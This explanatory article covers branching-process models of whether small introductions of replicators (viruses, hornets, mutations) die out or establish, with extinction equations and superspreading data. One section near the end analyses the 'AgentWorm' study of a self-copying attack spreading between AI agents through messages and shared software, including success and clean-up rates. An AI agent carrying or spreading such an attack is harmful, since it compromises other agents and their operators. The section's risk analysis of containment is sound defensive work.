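# Will a few copies die out or establish? Chance extinction of small introductions of replicators

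## What it means for a small introduction to fade out or establish

Chance extinction is the disappearance of a small population through bad luck in individual births and deaths, under conditions in which a larger population of the same kind would grow. It mainly affects introductions, in which a few copies of something that reproduces arrive in a place that had none, such as a virus in a traveller, a hornet queen in a shipping container, a computer worm on its first machine, or an AI agent that can install further copies of itself. The average number of new copies that each copy leaves partly determines whether an introduction dies out or establishes, but it matters less than one might expect.

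*A practical guide to mathematical methods for estimating infectious disease outbreak risks* (Southall, Ogi-Gittins and colleagues, 2023) reports from genomic studies that the virus behind COVID-19 entered the United Kingdom more than 1,000 times between January and June 2020. Only some of those arrivals started sustained chains of local transmission. The lockdown that began in March presumably explains some of the failures, but some arrivals would have failed anyway, because people differ in how many others they meet while infectious and many contacts don't transmit the virus.

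### Copies, offspring and averages

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself which can in turn make copies. The founders are the copies present at the start of an introduction, counting only those that can reproduce. Xia (2025) points out in *The Branching Process* that a colony of 1,000 bees with a single breeding queen is one founder. For an infection, the convenient unit is the infected host, and its offspring are the people or animals it infects directly.

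The founders are the starting generation, their direct offspring are the next, and so on. Generations are measured in steps of descent, not time, so a slow copy in the second generation may still be reproducing when the fourth has begun.

The offspring distribution gives the probability that one copy directly produces 0, 1, 2, 3 or more new copies in its lifetime. In Xia's invented record of 100 hornet queens, 50 leave no daughter queen that breeds, 30 leave one and 20 leave two. The mean is 0.7, and a line that keeps those odds is certain to die out. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the mean of the offspring distribution while hosts or resources are still plentiful. It depends on both the replicator and the place. For the real yellow-legged hornet, an Asian species that has invaded Europe, Xia cites a mean of 3.9 daughter queens per queen in France, where it has one distant competitor,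 and 1.3 in South Korea, where several close relatives had settled first.

### Why a mean of two can still mean failure

If a founder has an equal chance of leaving four offspring or none, the population doubles every generation on average. Suppose 1,000 separate places each start with one such founder. After one generation, about 500 places are empty and the other 500 hold four copies each. The total has doubled to about 2,000 copies, as expected, but half the lines have died out.

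In the second generation, a surviving line disappears only if all four of its copies fail. The chance of that is one in sixteen, so about 31 more lines are lost. About nine more disappear in the third generation. After that the losses almost stop, because the surviving lines have so many members that they are unlikely to all fail. In total, about 544 of the original 1,000 lines die out. The rule for eventual extinction in the University of Auckland's *Extinction in Branching Processes* gives the same figure, 54 per cent.

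A founder that always leaves exactly two offspring has the same mean as the four-or-none founder, but its line never dies out. The chance of extinction therefore depends on the spread of offspring numbers as well as the mean. The four-or-none founder is not an extreme case. Jagers (2009), in *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective*, reports that realistic patterns of human reproduction in historic times can combine a mean of two with an extinction probability of 0.75. Extinction is certain when the mean is one or less, unless every copy leaves exactly one successor, and survival is possible when the mean is above one.

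The one-in-sixteen calculation assumed that the four copies succeed or fail independently. That is reasonable for four travellers in four cities, but much less so for four copies in the same building or running the same flawed code. A branching process is a model in which every copy reproduces independently, with the same offspring distribution.

### Minor outbreaks, major outbreaks and establishment

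When the mean is well above one, repeated introductions tend to end either as minor outbreaks, which stop after a small number of copies, or as major outbreaks, which grow until hosts or resources run short. Few fall in between. *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics* includes 1,000 simulated epidemics with identical settings, of which 301 stopped after short, stuttering chains and 699 took off. Southall and colleagues see the same division in the Ebola outbreaks recorded from 1976 to 2020, where the two epidemics first detected in 2014 and 2018 were far larger than the rest.

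The line between fading out and establishing is a convention. Southall and colleagues mention work that counts a new pathogen as having emerged once it has caused 100 infections, while other researchers use a threshold of five. When each case infects well over one other on average, the choice hardly changes the estimated probability of a major outbreak, because few outbreaks end between those sizes. When the average is close to one, outbreaks of every size occur, so the probability depends a good deal on the threshold.

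A small introduction has established once it has grown large enough that all its separate lines are very unlikely to die out by chance. That size depends on the mean number of offspring per copy. Xia considers a replicator with a mean of 1.1 and moderate variation between copies. A single founder's line dies out 82 times in 100, but if it reaches 100 reproducing members, the chance that all 100 of their lines fail is about four in a billion. With a mean of two, the chance is already down to roughly one in eight million at ten members. These figures again apply only if the lines fail independently, which they don't when a frost or a software patch strikes all the members at once.

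### Three ways to disappear

Fade-out is the disappearance of a replicator by chance, and it can happen at different stages. Peel, Pulliam and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence*, separated these stages in simulations of an infection in wild mammals. They introduced one infected animal into a closed population, set the infection's R0 to four, and ran 1,000 ten-year simulations for each combination of settings.

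Some infections ended with fewer than five cases. This is early fade-out, which happens while susceptible hosts are still abundant. It occurred as often as branching-process theory predicts, which is one run in four when R0 is four.

Other infections took off, swept through the population and then vanished within two years of their arrival. The first wave is so large, and leaves so many animals immune, that each remaining case infects fewer than one other on average. The number of cases drops steeply, and for a while the infection is again down to a few copies. Chance can eliminate the infection before births supply enough new hosts. Epidemiologists call this epidemic fade-out or burnout. In *WKB theory of epidemic fade-out in stochastic populations*, Meerson and Sasorov (2009) found the typical route to this kind of extinction only where the average course of the epidemic oscillates, meaning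 that a trough follows the wave.

Parsons, Bolker and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of epidemic burnout in the stochastic SIR model*, calculated that in a human population of realistic size that mixes evenly, a typical short infection that leaves lasting immunity is almost certain to burn out after its first major epidemic. Real infections of that type do persist, so something besides births must keep them going.

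An infection may avoid fading out after its first wave if people who have recovered can catch it again. On the island of Tristan da Cunha, influenza came in two waves in 1971, and many islanders caught it twice. *Does homologous reinfection drive multiple-wave influenza outbreaks?* fitted a model to the island's cases and estimated the risk of fade-out between the waves at below 5 per cent, even in so small a community. The risk rose quickly only as the second wave declined and most of the reinfected people had gained long-term protection. In a conference talk on models in which immunity wanes, Bolker, Dushoff and colleagues concluded that the failure to prevent the initial emergence of SARS-CoV-2 practically guaranteed that it would persist. If they are right, chance extinction was a realistic prospect only before the virus became established.

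The last kind, endemic fade-out, is the extinction of a long-established population. Peel and colleagues applied the term to infections that had lasted at least two seasons. An established infection with a steady supply of new hosts fluctuates around a typical level, and in a finite population chance will eventually take it to zero. The survey *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) adds that this may take a long time. The time depends heavily on the number of hosts, a relation that the statistician Maurice Bartlett first drew from measles records. By this stage the founders' luck no longer affects the risk of extinction, so a low risk of endemic fade-out is no evidence that the next introduction elsewhere will succeed.

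### From dying surnames to epidemics

The theory of chance extinction began with the study of family lines. In the 1840s, French writers were discussing a supposed fatality that made noble and bourgeois families die out. On 29 March 1845, the statistician Jules Bienaymé read a short paper on the subject, *De la loi de multiplication et de la durée des familles*, to a learned society in Paris. He observed that families must die out if men leave fewer than one son each on average, and that they also die out, more slowly, if the average is exactly one. For example, if each man had equal chances of leaving two sons or none, about five of 100 families would remain after eleven or twelve centuries. If the average is above one, he wrote, the chance of extinction approaches a limit below certainty, which can be calculated.

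That is correct, but almost nobody noticed it. Jagers says that the economist and mathematician Augustin Cournot published a proof two years later, plausibly Bienaymé's own, and that historians of the subject found the proof only long afterwards.

Francis Galton, the English polymath, put the question again in the *Educational Times* in 1873. He imagined a nation of men, each with a different surname, colonising a district, and asked what proportion of the names would be extinct after a given number of generations. Henry Watson, a clergyman and mathematician, found the right method but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In 1874 he and Galton wrote in *Extinction of Families* that all surnames "tend to extinction in an indefinite time", even where the male population grows without limit. They reasoned that a lost name never comes back and that every generation brings another chance of loss.

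Both premises are true, but the chance of extinction in each later generation can shrink so quickly that the total never reaches certainty, as Watson and Galton's own figures suggest. In their example, a man has up to five sons and 1.25 on average. Of 1,000 names, 237 disappear in the first generation, 109 in the second, 27 in the fifth and six in the tenth, for a total of 533 over the ten generations. If the calculation continues indefinitely, the total approaches about 553. Watson noticed that certain extinction always satisfies his equation, but he overlooked the smaller solution, which applies whenever the mean number of sons exceeds one.

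The mistake stood for more than fifty years, although the Swedish historian Pontus Fahlbeck described the matter correctly in words around 1900. Jagers credits the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane with getting the theorem basically right in the 1920s and the Danish mathematician J. F. Steffensen with fully correcting the error in 1930, 85 years after Bienaymé's correct statement.

Haldane and his fellow geneticist Ronald Fisher had come to the problem through new mutations. A mutation starts in a single individual, so it counts as a founder, and even a useful one can die out by chance. By Xia's calculation, a mutation whose carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring than everyone else still disappears about 98 times in 100, which suggests that most beneficial mutations are lost.

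Finally, in the mid-1950s, the statisticians Peter Whittle and David Kendall applied the same reasoning to epidemics, with cases in place of sons. They showed that an epidemic may fail to start even when R0 is above one. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* credits Kendall with the result that, in the simplest model, the chance that an outbreak starting from one case dies out is one divided by R0.

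### What an assessor has to find out

Kendall's fraction covers one founder, one idealised kind of infection and conditions that never change. Anyone who has to judge a real introduction needs answers to a longer series of questions, each of which can alter the estimate that the earlier ones gave:

1. What is the offspring distribution, and what chance of extinction follows from it for one founder and for several?
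2. How unequally do the copies reproduce? If a few produce most of the offspring, failure is likelier at the same mean.
3. Do small groups grow more slowly per member than large ones, so that an introduction below some minimum size shrinks on average?
4. How much do conditions vary for the whole population at once, as in a hard winter?
5. Could a single event remove many copies together because they share a weakness?
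6. Does the replicator have features that lower its own risk while it is rare?
7. If it establishes, will it survive the first trough and the years after?
8. How far would early isolation of copies, and tracing of their offspring, raise the chance of fade-out?
9. How many introductions are likely, and how much do the failures so far reveal about the next one?

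## How to calculate the chance that the founders' lines die out

An assessor who knows the offspring distribution can calculate the extinction probability directly from it, provided that copies reproduce independently and conditions stay the same. The calculation uses the probability generating function, which packs the whole distribution into one formula. If a copy leaves no offspring with probability p₀, one with probability p₁, two with probability p₂ and so on, the generating function is

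G(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + p₃s³ + …

Here s is the chance that any one offspring's line fails. If a copy has k offspring, all k lines fail with probability sᵏ. G(s) averages this over the possible values of k, so it is the chance that the lines of all a copy's offspring fail. The function equals p₀ at s = 0 and 1 at s = 1, and its slope at s = 1 is the mean number of offspring.

### The extinction equation

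Let q be the extinction probability for one founder. Its line dies out if the founder has no offspring, or if the lines of all its offspring die out. Each offspring starts out with the same prospects as the founder had, so its line also dies out with probability q. Therefore

q = G(q).

For a founder that leaves four offspring or none with equal probability, the equation is q = ½ + ½q⁴. It has two solutions from 0 to 1, about 0.544 and 1, but the equation alone doesn't determine which is the chance that the founder's line dies out.

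Working forward one generation at a time gives qₙ, the chance that the line has died out by generation n. The founder is alive at the start, so q₀ = 0. After that, qₙ = G(qₙ₋₁), because the line has died out by generation n only if every offspring's line has died out within n − 1 generations. For the four-or-none founder, q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 0.5, 0.531 and 0.540, which match the successive losses of 500, 31 and nine lines in 1,000 described earlier. The sequence never falls, and it approaches 0.544.

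The University of Auckland notes prove that the sequence always leads to the smallest solution. Suppose r is any nonnegative solution of r = G(r). G(s) never decreases as s increases, so q₀ = 0 ≤ r implies q₁ = G(q₀) ≤ G(r) = r. Repeating this step shows that no later term exceeds r, so the limit can't exceed r either. Since the limit is itself a solution, it is the smallest one. The number 1 is also always a solution, which misled Watson.

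Repeating the step from zero is also the practical way to find q for a complicated distribution. Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, recommends it because it can't end at the wrong solution and because the value after n steps is useful in itself, as the chance of extinction within n generations.

### Why the mean has to exceed one

A graph of G(s) for s between 0 and 1, drawn with the diagonal line of height s, shows when a solution below 1 exists. The curve starts at height p₀ on the left and meets the diagonal in the top right corner, where its slope equals the mean number of offspring. If copies can leave two or more offspring, the curve gets steeper all the way from left to right.

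When the mean is one or less, the curve is flatter than the diagonal everywhere to the left of the corner, so it stays above the diagonal. The only solution is then 1, and extinction is certain. When the mean is above one, the curve dips below the diagonal just to the left of the corner. At the left-hand edge its height is p₀, which can't be negative, so it must meet the diagonal a second time, at q.

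If every copy leaves exactly one offspring, the curve is the diagonal, so the smallest solution is zero and the line continues forever as a single copy. With any other distribution whose mean is exactly one, extinction is certain, even though the expected number of copies stays at one in every generation. Fewer and fewer lines survive, but those that do are large enough to keep the average at one.

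### Geometric and Poisson offspring

In the simplest model of an infection, each infected host infects others at a constant rate β and recovers or dies at a constant rate γ. Whatever has happened so far, the next event in its infectious life is a new infection with probability β/(β + γ), and the end of that life with probability γ/(β + γ). To leave exactly k offspring, the host has to infect k times and then stop. With R0 = β/γ, the probability of this is

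R0ᵏ / (1 + R0)ᵏ⁺¹.

This is a geometric distribution. Zero is the most common outcome even when the mean is well above one. At R0 = 2, for example, a third of all hosts infect nobody. The generating function is 1/(1 + R0 − R0s), and setting it equal to s gives a quadratic equation with solutions 1 and 1/R0. When R0 is above one, q is therefore 1/R0, which is Kendall's result.

Southall and colleagues reach the same answer by looking only at the founder's next event. If the founder stops, the line is over. If it infects someone, there are two infected hosts whose lines must both fail, with probability q². So

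q = γ/(β + γ) + q²β/(β + γ),

which again has the solutions 1 and 1/R0.

The number of new infections per host follows a Poisson distribution if every host stays infectious for the same length of time and infects others at random moments during it. The extinction equation becomes q = exp(−R0(1 − q)), where exp is the exponential function. It has no simple solution, but at R0 = 2 the repeated calculation gives 0.135, 0.177 and 0.193, and settles at about 0.20. A geometric distribution with the same mean gives 0.50. The whole difference comes from the infectious period, which is fixed in the Poisson case and highly variable in the geometric case. *Epidemic modelling* (2008) concludes that variation in the infectious period is as important as R0 for the chance of a major outbreak.

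### Several founders

An introduction of n founders fails only if all n lines die out. If the lines are independent, the probability of this is qⁿ, and the chance of establishment is 1 − qⁿ. Southall and colleagues point out that the rule also holds when founders arrive at different times, as long as the conditions for transmission haven't changed.

For the chance of failure to be at most 5 per cent, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(q), where ln is the natural logarithm. With geometric offspring, that means 32 founders at R0 = 1.1, eight at R0 = 1.5, five at R0 = 2 and three at R0 = 3. The table compares five distributions with a mean of two.

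| Offspring per copy | Variance | Extinction probability for one founder | Founders for a 95% chance of establishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always two | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Poisson | 2 | 0.20 | 2 |
| None (1 in 3) or three (2 in 3) | 2 | 0.37 | 3 |
| Geometric | 6 | 0.50 | 5 |
| None or four, equally likely | 4 | 0.54 | 5 |

The Poisson and none-or-three distributions have the same mean and variance, yet one founder's line dies out almost twice as often in the none-or-three case. The line also dies out more often in the four-or-none case than in the geometric case, although the four-or-none variance is smaller. The chance of dying out depends heavily on how many copies leave no copies of their own, which can't be determined from the variance.

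Epidemiologists have used the geometric version of the rule during emergencies. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) mentions its use in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 to estimate the chance of sustained transmission if the virus reached Nigeria. Other researchers applied it at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, before any country outside China had detected a case.

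When founders are of different kinds, each kind has its own extinction probability. Southall and colleagues give an example with two age groups. An infected child infects 1.5 other children and 0.35 adults on average, while an infected adult infects 0.35 children and 0.8 adults. The extinction probabilities are the smallest solution of two linked equations, one for each age group. They imply a 42 per cent chance of a major outbreak from one infected child and 26 per cent from one infected adult. If the outbreak starts with one of each, multiplying their extinction probabilities gives a 43 per cent chance that both lines die out, which leaves a 57 per cent chance of a major outbreak.

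The distinction can affect where controls should go. Southall and colleagues report that Mugabi and colleagues studied bluetongue, a livestock disease, and found that a major outbreak was more likely when infected cattle brought the virus in than when infected midges did. They concluded that keeping out infected cattle would reduce the risk most.

The calculation need not treat a founder that can't reproduce yet as a separate kind. *Indication of demographic and epidemiological data on early-stage risks* (2026) extends the smallest-solution rule to any number of age groups. In its model, a person who is still incubating the infection poses the same risk as someone of the same age who is already infectious, because incubation delays the infections they cause without changing the number.

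### When the mean is only just above one

Close to a mean of one, the details of the distribution stop mattering and the variance is enough. Let m be the mean, σ² the variance and p = 1 − q the chance that one founder's line survives. When p is small, the curve near the corner is approximately

G(1 − p) ≈ 1 − mp + ½G″(1)p²,

where G″(1), which measures how sharply the curve bends, equals σ² + m² − m. Setting this equal to 1 − p gives p ≈ 2(m − 1)/G″(1). Since m² − m is almost zero when m is close to one,

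p ≈ 2(m − 1)/σ².

Haldane's rule for new mutations is a special case. Here s stands for the mutation's advantage, so carriers leave 1 + s offspring on average. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, its variance is also about one, and the mutation's chance of surviving is about 2s. With an advantage of 1 per cent, that chance is about 2 per cent, which accounts for Xia's figure of 98 losses in 100.

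The approximation is good for small margins. At a mean of 1.1, it gives a survival chance of 18.2 per cent for Poisson offspring (the exact figure is 17.6) and 8.7 per cent for geometric offspring (the exact figure is 9.1). At a mean of two it is useless, since it gives a survival chance of 100 per cent for Poisson offspring when the true chance is about 80 per cent.

A small error in the mean also greatly changes the number of founders needed. A 95 per cent chance of establishment requires roughly 3/p founders. With Poisson offspring, that is about 150 at a mean of 1.01, 75 at 1.02 and 16 at 1.1. Few field estimates of a reproduction number are precise enough to distinguish between these means.

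### How quickly failed lines disappear

With constant rates of reproduction and removal, there is an exact formula for the chance that one founder's line has died out by time t. Miller gives the differential equation, and its solution is

q(t) = γ(exp(gt) − 1) / (β exp(gt) − γ),

where g = β − γ is the average growth rate. At R0 = 2, the chance is 39 per cent after one average lifetime of a copy, 46 per cent after two and 49 per cent after three. The eventual figure is 50 per cent, so more than three-quarters of the lines that will ever fail have gone within one average lifetime. A line that is still alive after three has only a 2.5 per cent chance of dying out later. At R0 = 1.1 the losses are slower. Just over half of the failures happen within one average lifetime, and it takes ten to reach 95 per cent.

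Lines that die out do so early because their copies average fewer than one offspring each. A founder's line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do, so founders with many offspring are rare among those whose lines die out. Jagers and Lagerås (2007) show in *Supercritical general branching processes conditioned on extinction are subcritical* that, among lines that die out, the probability of having k offspring changes from pₖ to pₖqᵏ⁻¹, where q is the chance that a single founder's line dies out. The new mean is the slope of the generating function at q, and it is always below one. They prove that the same holds when a copy's lifespan depends on how and when it reproduces, so the result also applies when generations overlap.

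In the constant-rate model, the adjustment swaps the rates of reproduction and removal, a swap that *Convergence Rates for the Degree Distribution in a Dynamic Network Model* (2015) also uses in a proof. A doomed line with R0 = 2 therefore behaves like a line with R0 = 0.5 and contains two copies in total on average, counting the founder. With R0 = 1.1, the average rises to 11. If only failed introductions are on record, they are poor evidence that a replicator is weak, because replicators with R0 = 2 and R0 = 0.5 leave the same pattern of failures.

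Miller also gives formulas for the sizes of small outbreaks. With geometric offspring and R0 = 2, about 33 introductions in 100 die out with only the founder, seven with two copies in total, and three with three in total. Only about three in 100 die out after exceeding five copies in total.

The average surviving line is larger than the average across all lines. At R0 = 2, the expected size of the third generation is eight copies. But with geometric offspring, seven lines in 15 have died out by then, so the surviving lines average 15 copies. Miller concludes from this that a response scaled to the overall average is too big if the disease has already died out and too small if it has established.

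### The outbreak threshold

The rule for several founders works just as well part-way through an outbreak, with the copies now alive in place of the founders. Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, used it to ask how many infected hosts there must be before chance extinction ceases to be a serious possibility. With geometric offspring, the extinction probability for I infected hosts is 1/R0 multiplied by itself I times. Their outbreak threshold is

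T₀ = 1/ln(R0).

At R0 = 1.25, T₀ is about 4.5 infected hosts. T₀ gives only an order of magnitude, because an outbreak that has just reached it still has a 37 per cent chance of dying out. To bring that chance down to a chosen value c, an outbreak needs at least −ln(c)/ln(R0) infected hosts. For a 1 per cent chance of extinction, that is 21 hosts at R0 = 1.25 and seven at R0 = 2.

The threshold refers to hosts that are currently infectious, whereas health authorities usually count reported cases. Hartfield and Alizon adjust for this by multiplying the threshold by the proportion of infections that are detected. If one in five is detected, the threshold of 21 hosts at R0 = 1.25 corresponds to about four known cases. Reporting delays lower the figure further, since the outbreak keeps growing before the reports arrive.

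They applied the idea to two outbreaks, this time requiring an extinction probability below 0.1 per cent. The outbreaks were smallpox that escaped from a Birmingham laboratory in 1966, with an estimated R0 of 1.6, and SARS that reached Singapore in 2003, with an estimated R0 of 1.63. Their paper gave thresholds of nine infections for smallpox and 27 for SARS, but Hartfield and Alizon (2017), in *Correction*, raised these to 19 and 54. If the number of people each patient infected followed a geometric distribution, both thresholds would be about 15. SARS has the higher threshold because a few patients caused most of the infections.

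In Birmingham, doctors didn't recognise the disease until about the 45th case. In Singapore, 57 cases had come to light by 22 March, when strict controls began. The correction matters here. Some of those 57 people had probably stopped being infectious by then, so the outbreak may still have been below a threshold of 54, though it could easily have passed one of 27.

### Small host populations and means close to one

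A branching process can grow without limit, but in a real outbreak some contacts reach hosts that are already infected. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) proves that the early phase of an epidemic behaves more and more like a branching process as the population grows. According to the survey *Stochastic epidemic models*, the two agree while the number of infectious contacts is small compared with the square root of the population size. In a population of N hosts, k random contacts form about k²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in N chance of landing on the same host. Repeats therefore become likely once k approaches the square root of N. For 1,000 hosts the square root is about 32, and the survey advises using the branching-process figures only for outbreaks of up to about 20.

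*SEIRS epidemics in growing populations* (2017) uses this limit to define a minor outbreak as one in which the number of infected individuals never exceeds the square root of the initial population.

In a very small population, an outbreak may run short of hosts before it reaches the outbreak threshold. Hartfield and Alizon calculated that for the typical epidemic to reach T₀, R0 has to exceed 1.34 among 100 hosts but only 1.06 among 10,000.

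Even where hosts are plentiful, the choice of cut-off between minor and major outbreaks matters when the mean is close to one. The constant-rate model shows by how much. With unlimited hosts, the chance that one founder's line ever has M members at the same time is

(1 − 1/R0) / (1 − 1/R0ᴹ).

At R0 = 2, this is 52 per cent for five members and 50 per cent for ten or more. At R0 = 1.1, it is 24 per cent for five members, 15 per cent for ten, 11 per cent for 20 and 9 per cent for 50. Thompson and colleagues note that reproduction numbers close to one matter in practice because control measures often aim to push the number below one.

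### Major outbreaks that stay within the available resources

A major outbreak doesn't necessarily overwhelm the people who have to deal with it, even where minor and major outbreaks are clearly separate in size. Thompson and colleagues simulated an infection with R0 = 2 that leaves lasting immunity, in a population of 1,000. Almost every outbreak infected either 1 to 20 people or 700 to 860. The standard estimate of the chance of a major outbreak, 0.5, was accurate. But the chance that more than 250 people would be ill at the same time, and so exceed a capacity of 250 hospital beds, was practically zero. The average course of such an epidemic peaks at about 150 simultaneous infections, although it eventually infects far more people.

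The answer would be different for a stock of 250 treatments, one for each patient, because almost every major outbreak would exhaust it. The chance of running out would be about 0.5. Thompson and colleagues also mention the plague in the English village of Eyam in 1665–66. It killed some 250 of about 350 inhabitants, although model fits suggest that no more than about 30 were infected at once. The outbreak was catastrophic in total infections and duration, but a small hospital could have held all the patients at any one time. An assessor therefore has to decide what counts as a serious outbreak before calculating its probability.

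### Does an R0 above one guarantee an outbreak?

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied a self-copying attack on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. In an isolated test network, infected agents passed the attack to others through ordinary messages and shared software. The team then projected the attack's spread through 40,000 agents on the OpenClaw platform, and wrote that any R0 above one "guarantees a self-sustaining exponential outbreak".

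An R0 above one makes such an outbreak possible but not inevitable, and its probability is 1 − q for one initial infection. Miller calls the belief that it is inevitable "a common misconception". Hartfield and Alizon make a similar mistake when they write that an outbreak is certain in an infinite population of susceptible hosts. Unlimited hosts let a successful line grow without limit, but the first infected host may still infect nobody. Miller's calculation assumes an unlimited population, and q is still above zero.

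The AgentWorm projection can't show early failures because it is deterministic. It tracks the average number of infected agents, so whenever that average grows, even a small introduction always grows. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per interaction cycle, and that the attack succeeds in 40 to 84 per cent of cases, depending on the language model. This gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle, which they call R0. Once operators clean up an infected agent, it can be infected again.

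Their own rates are enough to estimate the chance of failure. They convert new infections per cycle into a continuous rate β = ln(1 + new infections), and the share of infected agents cleaned up per cycle into a rate γ = −ln(1 − share). In their model, the infected share settles at 1 − γ/β, where β times the uninfected share equals γ. In the random version of the same model, 1 − γ/β is also the chance that a single infection establishes, so the chance that it dies out is γ/β.

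If operators clean up half of the infected agents in each cycle, Zhang and colleagues project that 37 to 58 per cent of agents will be infected in the long run. By the same arithmetic, a single initial infection has a 37 to 58 per cent chance of establishing rather than dying out. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take four to seven independent initial infections. If operators clean up only 5 per cent per cycle, "guarantees" is only a slight exaggeration, because a single infection dies out just 3 to 5 per cent of the time.

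A further problem is that Zhang and colleagues use the name R0 for new infections in one cycle. The basic reproduction number counts offspring over a copy's whole life, and how long an infection lasts depends on clean-up. They calculate a separate threshold, β/γ, which must exceed one for the infection to persist. By that threshold, an infection with a per-cycle figure of 2.0 can't persist if operators clean up more than two-thirds of infected agents per cycle, and one with a figure of 4.2 can't persist if they clean up more than about 81 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent clean-up can't prevent a large outbreak by itself, but they tested no rate above 50 per cent per cycle, and their own equations give a rate at which clean-up alone would prevent one.

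## How to allow for copies that reproduce very unequally

Two replicators with the same R0 can have very different chances of establishing if one of them relies on a few prolific copies. In South Korea's 2015 outbreak, 186 people caught MERS, a coronavirus disease. *Stochastic two-group models with transmission dependent on host infectivity or susceptibility* (2018) reports that two of them infected 106 others. The other 184 infected at most 79 people between them, or fewer than one for every two patients. If they had travelled to a new city while infectious, most of these 184 would probably not have started an outbreak there, but either of the two superspreaders could have.

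### The negative binomial distribution

The usual way to model such differences is to give each copy its own expected number of offspring. These expected numbers follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves that can be heavily skewed, with mean R. The actual number of offspring then varies by chance around each copy's expected number, following a Poisson distribution. Across all copies, the result is a negative binomial distribution, which *Ancestral process for infectious disease outbreaks with superspreading* (2025) calls a frequent choice for outbreaks of this kind. Its variance is

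R + R²/k,

where k is the dispersion parameter. The smaller k is, the fewer copies produce most of the offspring. A k of one gives the geometric distribution, and a very large k gives almost exactly the Poisson distribution.

The share of copies that leave no offspring is (1 + R/k)⁻ᵏ, and the extinction equation becomes

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)⁻ᵏ.

With R = 2 and k = 0.1, the variance is 42. About 74 per cent of copies leave no offspring, and the 6 per cent that leave ten or more produce 69 per cent of all offspring. Starting from zero, the repeated calculation gives 0.738, 0.833 and 0.863, and settles at about 0.89, which is the chance that one founder's line dies out. An introduction of ten founders therefore fails about 31 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of establishment requires 26 founders, compared with five when k = 1.

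| k (with R = 2) | Copies that leave no offspring | Extinction probability for one founder | Chance that ten founders all fail | Founders for a 95% chance of establishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 0.89 | 31% | 26 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 0.81 | 12% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.64 | 1% | 7 |
| 1 (geometric) | 33% | 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| Very large (Poisson) | 14% | 0.20 | Almost zero | 2 |

Epiverse-TRACE, which publishes software for epidemiologists, has a function that does this calculation. In its worked example, with R of 1.5, k of 0.1 and ten initial infections, the chance of an epidemic is 50 per cent. With a geometric offspring distribution, it would be 98 per cent.

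Unequal reproduction matters even more when the mean is barely above one. At R = 1.1, 16 founders are enough with Poisson offspring, but about 175 are needed when k is 0.1.

All these figures apply when nobody knows what kind of copy the founder is. Knowing can change the estimate a lot. In the two-group study's example, one person in ten is a superspreader who infects 25 others on average, and everyone else infects 0.4, so R0 is 2.86. Solving the study's equations with these values gives a 74 per cent chance of a major outbreak if the founder is a superspreader, 4 per cent if the founder is anyone else, and about 11 per cent if the founder is picked at random.

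### What the tracing of SARS and other diseases found

*Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues, 2005) provides the standard evidence on unequal transmission, using contact-tracing data from eight diseases that pass directly between people. For the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, the data showed how many people each of the first 57 patients infected. The best-fitting k was 0.16, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.64. By that estimate, 73 per cent of patients would each infect fewer than one person on average, while 6 per cent would each infect more than eight.

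With this k and an R0 of 1.63, an outbreak that starts from one case has a 0.88 probability of dying out, which accounts for Hartfield and Alizon's corrected SARS threshold of 54 infections. Their smallpox threshold of 19 corresponds to a k of about 0.65.

Measles, like SARS, spread very unevenly, whereas pneumonic plague and Ebola in Uganda spread more evenly, with estimates of k above one. A k measured for one disease is therefore a poor guide to the k of another, even if the two have the same R0.

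Lloyd-Smith and colleagues concluded that unequal transmission makes outbreaks rarer but more explosive. The expected size of a generation doesn't depend on k, so if fewer lines survive, those that do must be larger on average. With R = 2 and k = 0.1, only about 14 per cent of lines still have members in the third generation, and these average about 59 copies each, compared with 15 for surviving lines when offspring numbers are geometric. Anyone who sees only the outbreaks that take off will therefore tend to overestimate R0, and with it the chance that the next introduction succeeds.

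### How to estimate k, and what biases it

Investigators estimate k by listing how many others each known case infected, including the cases that infected nobody, and finding the R and k that make the list most probable. The list has to be long because most of the information comes from the rare prolific copies. With R = 2 and k = 0.1, a sample of 20 copies has a 27 per cent chance of containing none that left ten or more offspring, which would make reproduction look weaker and more even than it is.

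*A quantitative compendium of COVID-19 epidemiology* (2020) lists an early estimate of k = 0.4 for COVID-19 in Singapore, with an interval from 0.1 to infinity. At R = 2, a 95 per cent chance of establishment would take between two and 26 founders, depending on where k falls in that interval.

How missed cases affect the estimates depends on which cases are missed. If investigators miss each infected contact with the same probability, independently of the others, the estimate of R falls in proportion but the estimate of k stays the same. But cases that infected nobody are often easier to miss, because investigators can't trace them back from later patients. Suppose that R is 2, k is 0.1 and investigators overlook half of the cases that infected nobody. R then appears to be 3.2, and k, estimated from the share of cases that infected nobody, appears to be about 0.19. An assessor would conclude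 that ten founders are enough when 26 are needed.

Other gaps in the data lead investigators to undercount offspring. *Stopping the SuperSpreader Epidemic, Part III* (2014) points out that when contact data are missing, investigators classify people infected by a known case as sporadic cases, and so attribute too few infections to the known case. Its estimates of R0 were too low even in simulations with 2,000 source cases, and the usual statistical corrections didn't remove the bias. *The role of super-spreaders in modeling of SARS-CoV-2* (2022) adds that tracing concentrates on contacts the patient knows about. It suggests that estimates in which 10 to 20 per cent of cases cause 80 per cent of infections may understate the inequality. It also argues that such studies probably don't reveal the shape of the offspring distribution when R0 is above one. Its own model uses a fat-tailed alternative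 to the negative binomial, in which extreme spreaders are more common.

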